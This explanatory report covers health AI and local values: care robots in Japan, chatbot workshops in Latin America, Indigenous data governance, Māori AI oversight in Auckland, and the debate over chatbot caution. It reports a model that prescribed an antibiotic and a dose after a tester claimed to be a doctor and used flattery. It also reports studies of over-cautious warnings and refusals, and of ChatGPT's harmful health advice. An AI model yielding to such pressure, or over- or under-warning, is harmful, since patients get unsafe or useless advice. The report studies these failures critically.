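Japanese care homes have not adopted robots as widely as the claim suggests either. The anthropologist James Wright, in *Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care* (2023), cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions in which only about 10% had introduced a care robot. In a 2021 study of 444 people who provided care at home, 2% had used one. Any general fondness for robots has not been enough to bring them into most care homes, though the low use could reflect cost and extra work for staff rather than dislike of robots.

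A care home in Osaka would learn more by asking its residents than by consulting any of these surveys. It would need to ask about each function separately, because a resident might welcome help getting out of bed but refuse a camera that lets her daughter watch her. If the resident can decide for herself, her daughter's worry is a reason to discuss the camera with her, but the home still needs her consent. If she has advanced dementia, someone else may have to decide, and her daughter may know best what she would have wanted. Staff should still turn the camera off if it visibly distresses her.

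## What happens when health AI meets local values in practice?

Most studies of health AI and local values record what people want from a system, often before anyone has built it. They help designers see where a system might fit badly, although the cause of a bad fit is often a distant clinic or missing data rather than a clash of values. Very few researchers have checked whether adapting a system to a culture makes patients healthier.

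### A health chatbot for Latin America

In May and June 2024, researchers from Britain, Peru and Argentina held eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans on how a chatbot might help with health care. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) analyses the seven that followed a pilot in London: six in Peru and Argentina, and one with migrants in Cardiff. Laypeople met separately from health and computing professionals, so that patients would not hold back in front of doctors.

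Each group made up a story about a health conversation from simple drawings, which let people draw on their own lives without revealing them. Over lunch, the researchers set up GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to play a character from the story. Participants talked to this character and then discussed what a health chatbot should do. Their answers express hopes and worries rather than experience, because they were not trying out a health service.

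Participants wanted a chatbot that could say where to get care and which tests to ask for, help people between appointments, and suggest food they could buy locally. Some wanted it on WhatsApp, which needs little bandwidth. Professionals thought patients might tell a computer embarrassing things that they hid from a doctor. Some participants insisted that it should never diagnose, prescribe or pretend to be human, and several feared that clinics would use it to replace staff. A professional in Córdoba found that the model's limits were weak. It declined to prescribe at first, but named an antibiotic when the professional mentioned being a doctor, and gave a dose after some flattery.

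The clearest problem of value fit concerned the family. Peters and colleagues found that patients and relatives often make health decisions together, while designers usually picture one user talking to one machine. But the participants did not always approve of their families' role. A layperson in Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, described wives living with in-laws whose generation believes that babies should be born at home. Another said that husbands and in-laws often stop women from seeing a doctor. A chatbot that told a pregnant woman to get her in-laws' agreement before going to a clinic would fit the custom, but it might keep her from going. Defenders of relational autonomy would ask whether these relatives support her judgement or override it.

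Other customs are harder to classify. A layperson in Lima said that clinics turn away older people who arrive without their children. Staff may believe that care is a family duty, or they may have nobody free to help a frail patient get home. The workshops could not establish the reason, which a designer would need to know before treating the practice as a value.

Health AI can give advice that doesn't fit local life for reasons that have little to do with values. Peters and colleagues imagine a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The user would feel that the chatbot knew nothing about life there, but the cause of the mismatch is poverty and infrastructure. Language may also be a cause. Participants in Argentina found that the model understood local slang, but all the workshops were in Spanish, although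 Peru has 48 Indigenous languages.

The researchers propose a Pluriversal Framework to help designers find such problems. "Pluriversal" refers to a world with room for many ways of living and knowing.

| Part of the framework | What designers examine | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Emotions, knowledge, medical history | Can a dementia carer use the chatbot in a public place? |
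| Relationships | Family duties, dependence, community | Does it allow for an expectant father's worries about money? |
| Ecosystems | Health services, transport, climate, traditions | Can the carer actually get the medicine? |
| Themes that cut across all three | Tools, concepts, norms, values, power and discrimination | Which household items used in childbirth might the training data omit? |

Used as a checklist, the framework would probably help designers catch the air filter problem. It is less helpful for fixing problems, because it groups poverty with values although they need different remedies. It also tells designers to look for unequal power without saying whose wishes a chatbot should follow when a husband and wife disagree. Peters and colleagues do not report testing whether designers who use the framework build better chatbots. They also suggest a simpler approach, in which a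 chatbot asks people about their situation instead of trying to imitate their culture. That would suit the many users who do not share their neighbours' customs.

### What developers in 13 countries reported

*Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports on interviews with 21 people who study or build health AI in 13 countries, including Lebanon, Kenya, Indonesia and Mexico. The project focused on sexual, maternal and reproductive health. The researchers recruited mainly people with grants from a Canadian development agency that also funded the study. They interviewed no patients, and no more than three people in any country.

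**Hierarchy** affected whether a project could start. One participant said that in some communities developers have to speak to chiefs and opinion leaders, who introduce the team to everyone else once they agree with the project. Like the approval of household heads in northern Ghana, the leaders' approval gives a team access but does not replace each villager's consent. The study does not report what happens to a villager who objects after the chief has agreed.

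Trust depended partly on whom women would be talking to. Participants said that women in some countries are uncomfortable discussing health problems with men, and that people in some Muslim societies rarely talk openly about maternal health. Women might therefore not use a service that passed their questions to male doctors, even if it was accurate. In this case, the designers could easily respect the norm by letting each woman choose whom she talks to.

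The researchers also conclude that people in these countries understand fairness in their own way, as part of inclusion and social responsibility. The evidence for this is thin. One participant said that fairness and inclusion could be combined, but another, from Uganda, described the distinction between such terms as "a little bit of a blah in my mind". Others admitted they lacked training in AI ethics, and one was "just guessing". Some of these answers may express a local ethic, but others sound like confusion about jargon. When asked about ethics, many participants thought first of privacy, consent and data ownership, as many Europeans would.

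Many of the problems participants described would remain even if a system matched local values perfectly. One participant estimated that 60–70% of people in their country had no regular internet access. Another pointed out that public hospitals lack the equipment to produce the images an AI system would analyse. According to one developer, companies in Mexico either seek approval abroad to gain credibility or release their product without it, because no authority can stop them.

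### Indigenous control over health data

The chief in that example controlled access to people, but many Indigenous peoples also claim control over data, including records that a hospital already holds. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are the best-known statement of how others should respect that claim. ELOKA, a programme that works with Arctic communities on their data, traces them to a workshop in Botswana in November 2018. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds the questions of who benefits from sharing data and who may refuse to share it.

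Individual consent cannot settle those questions for a group. In the earlier example of a village's HIV rate, even if every patient in the data had consented, their neighbours would also face the stigma, and nobody could have refused on the neighbours' behalf.

| | Individual consent | CARE principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The patient | The Indigenous people, through its governing bodies |
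| What the decision covers | The patient's own data | Data about the people, their lands, resources and knowledge |
| What data users owe | Clear information, and respect for a refusal | Benefits for the people, and an account of how the data support them |
| Main gap | Harm to the group | A member who disagrees with the group |

The CARE principles in *Indigenous Data Governance* give authority to "Indigenous Peoples and governing bodies". A hospital could require the community's permission for a project and each patient's permission to include her own records, so that nobody's records would be included against her will. But the principles, like UNESCO's Recommendation, do not settle what happens when a member wants to contribute her records and her council refuses.

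### Māori oversight of algorithms in Auckland

One of the better-documented attempts to put such ideas into practice comes from Waitematā, a district of Auckland, New Zealand, with about 650,000 people. Its public health service reviewed international guidance on AI, including WHO's, and decided that the guidance did not deal adequately with Māori rights over data. *An example of governance for AI in health services* (Whittaker, Dobson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the service instead treated Māori data as a *taonga*, or treasure, and based its approach on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

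Te Whatu Ora Waitematā's AI Governance Group decides on proposals to use AI, and the service says publicly that the group reviews every one. Its members represent Māori health, Pacific Island health, patients, clinicians, lawyers, data specialists and outside AI experts. The group first asks whether AI is appropriate for the problem, then considers eight areas, including Māori perspectives. Developers have to consider, for example, whether Māori patients and clinicians helped design the tool, and whether Māori would benefit collectively as well as individually.

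This shared oversight within a health service falls short of the authority to control that CARE describes. Whittaker and colleagues mention no veto for the Māori members. The group can withhold its approval when someone proposes an idea, asks for data or wants to use a finished tool on patients. But Whittaker and colleagues report no project that the group refused, so it is unclear what would happen if clinicians wanted a tool and the Māori members opposed it.

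The group changed the process after reviewing the first proposals, which included software to spot early diabetic eye disease and a score for predicting which COVID patients would need hospital care. It added questions about clinicians' business interests in a tool, monitoring after release, what happens if a company changes hands, and how the public health system would share in any benefits. Patients anywhere might want these safeguards. In a survey of 1,377 Waitematā patients, the vast majority were comfortable with the service pooling their data to improve care, as long as it protected their privacy and supervised the work properly. In 12 later interviews, people became less comfortable when a company might profit. One interviewee, quoted in *Exploring patient perspectives on the secondary use of their personal health information*, wanted "fierce watchdogs" from outside the service's management.

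Oversight cannot make up for missing data. Māori are under-represented in the district's records, partly because of mistrust, unsuitable services and racism in the health system. The group can require developers to test an eye-screening tool on Māori patients, but the test will be weak if few Māori have had their eyes photographed. Better access to eye clinics would improve accuracy more than another question on the form. Whittaker and colleagues also concede that the Māori who took part may not reflect the wider Māori population.

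The model has since spread. Whittaker (2025) explains in *Integrating AI into NZ's healthcare system* that a central group became necessary when 20 district health boards merged into one national organisation. According to its March 2024 terms of reference, published in Health New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group*, the national group advises developers and endorses particular uses of AI. Its remit includes "social and cultural licenses", meaning roughly whether the public and particular communities accept a use. Health New Zealand says the country still needs a separate framework for Māori data sovereignty, made by Māori. It cites findings by the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty, that the authorities had failed to protect Māori information or make it available to Māori.

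New Zealand therefore provides good evidence that a health service can make Indigenous oversight part of its routine. Whether this makes patients better off is unknown, and Whittaker and colleagues expect that only audits of tools in use will show how well the framework works.

The wider literature has the same limit. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* (Khan, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on Canada, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Fifteen called for Indigenous people to help design AI systems. Since the 18 include policy documents and conceptual papers, the count shows how widely people recommend co-design but provides little evidence of what it achieves. Khan and colleagues offer their own framework as a starting point that nobody has yet validated.

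Their review shows how distrust can leave gaps in health data. In small rural American Indian and Alaska Native communities, a leaked diagnosis can have serious social consequences. People who fear a leak may stay out of datasets, and the resulting tools may then work less well for them. Many communities also lack the funds and infrastructure to build their own AI, and New Zealand's health ministry has noted that spending on other programmes may sometimes reduce inequality more than new technology would.

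### How cautious should a health chatbot be?

No tribal council or hospital committee reviews what a general chatbot tells someone at home. Its developer sets one level of caution for all users, whether they live beside a hospital or a day's journey from one.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that developers have set the level of caution too high. They say that people differ over how much risk is reasonable, even though safety looks like a universal value, and that models reflect both their designers' culture and companies' fear of being sued. Excessive warnings can also increase anxiety and lead to needless tests and visits, some of which carry risks.

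In an illustrative test in August 2025, Guo and colleagues put 21 questions to three chatbots. In one question, a user had walked past a dog, was not sure whether it had touched them, and asked about rabies. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 of its 21 answers, GPT-5 in four, and the Chinese model Qwen in none. The results support the claim that warnings can be bad for anxious people, but the test was tiny, and the questions came from two of the researchers, who had experience of obsessive-compulsive disorder. The test also did not compare countries, so the researchers' suggestion that one standard of caution fails people in other cultures remains untested.

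Outright refusal, the most obvious way to withhold health information, has become rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four models declined to answer medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, or about 16 times in 3,600, and about 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-4o's refusals in Swahili and Zulu could come from OpenAI's policies or from the model's weaker grasp of those languages, and there is no sign that they reflect the speakers' values. The count includes only answers with no useful content, so it excludes vague replies that leave out the dose or the danger signs.

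Language also affects how accurate a model's medical answers are. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares models' medical performance in 20 languages and finds large gaps, especially for languages with little training text. Adapting a model's manner to a Zulu speaker's culture is not enough if the model recommends the wrong treatment.

The best evidence for more caution comes from real conversations. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Another AI model rated 21% to 26% of these as high-risk, depending on the country. One of the researchers then read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was, and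 in 61 the advice was wrong or harmful. In one case, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease.

Newer models did not solve the problem either. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. For these users, too little caution seems to have been a more serious fault than too much.

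The study's risk scores, however, came from a model that rated answers lower if they lacked adequate safeguards, such as a referral. The model applied the same scale in all four countries and did not account for the downsides of a needless warning. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had no data on health outcomes, and their volunteers were online workers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, who may live closer to a doctor than many others in their countries.

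A needless warning does more harm in some places than in others. Suppose 100 parents describe the same fever, two of the children need a hospital, and nobody can tell which two from the messages. If all 100 are sent to the hospital, 98 families in a city lose an afternoon. In a remote village, 98 families might lose a week's income, and some would ignore the next warning. Parents in both places love their children equally but live at different distances from a hospital, so this case for varying the level of caution rests on infrastructure rather than culture.

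This is not a reason to give villagers less information or fewer warnings. A good answer would explain how to care for the child at home and list the signs that mean the family must leave for medical care at once. Telling them only to "see a doctor" is too cautious to help, and it is unsafe because it leaves out those signs.

Both groups want chatbots to take more account of the person asking, but they disagree about how. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the rating model consider what users had revealed in earlier chats, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were rated high-risk. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. They therefore want safety checks that use a personal profile, perhaps stored on the user's device. Guo and colleagues object to giving AI companies people's mental health histories, and would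 rather have the model pick up clues from the question itself. Privacy could matter even more to a woman whose relatives read her phone, since a profile that made the chatbot's answers safer for her might also reveal private information to them.

### Has adaptation helped anyone?

People's preferences can be a poor guide to which design is best for them. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural India four versions of a chatbot with identical health content but different appeals to social norms. The workers liked the story-based version best, but it encouraged them to rely on the chatbot too much. The version that appealed to authority helped them trust the chatbot about as much as they should, even though they liked it least.

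Many projects collect little more than users' opinions. *Socheton* (2025), which describes a Bengali tool for reproductive health, showed users a video and a prototype with no connection to the live service, out of concern that a real trial would expose them to stigma. That was considerate, but it limited the study to opinions. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), on a menstrual health chatbot for Pakistan, cites earlier studies in which matching a chatbot's tone and directness to local expectations made it easier and more pleasant to use. Khan and colleagues mention one source that links culturally safe AI with better outcomes, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

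*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes an evaluation of Myna Bolo, a chatbot that a Mumbai charity developed to give women advice on sexual and reproductive health. The researchers drew 330 questions from HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, and argue that such benchmarks can overlook whether an answer suits the region. If they are right, a charity could adapt its chatbot well to its region and see its score stay the same or even fall.

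Contraception shows why it matters how researchers measure a chatbot's success. According to *OpenBloom* (2026), a reproductive health chatbot in urban India gave women individualistic advice that ignored the family's role in the decision, even after its developers had worked hard on its instructions. If they changed it to suggest talking to a husband or mother-in-law first, families might well rate it higher. But a woman hiding her contraception from them would be worse off, and she is unlikely to say so in a survey that her relatives can see. Researchers would have to ask women privately, some months later, whether they had got the contraception they wanted and whether anyone had found out against their wishes.
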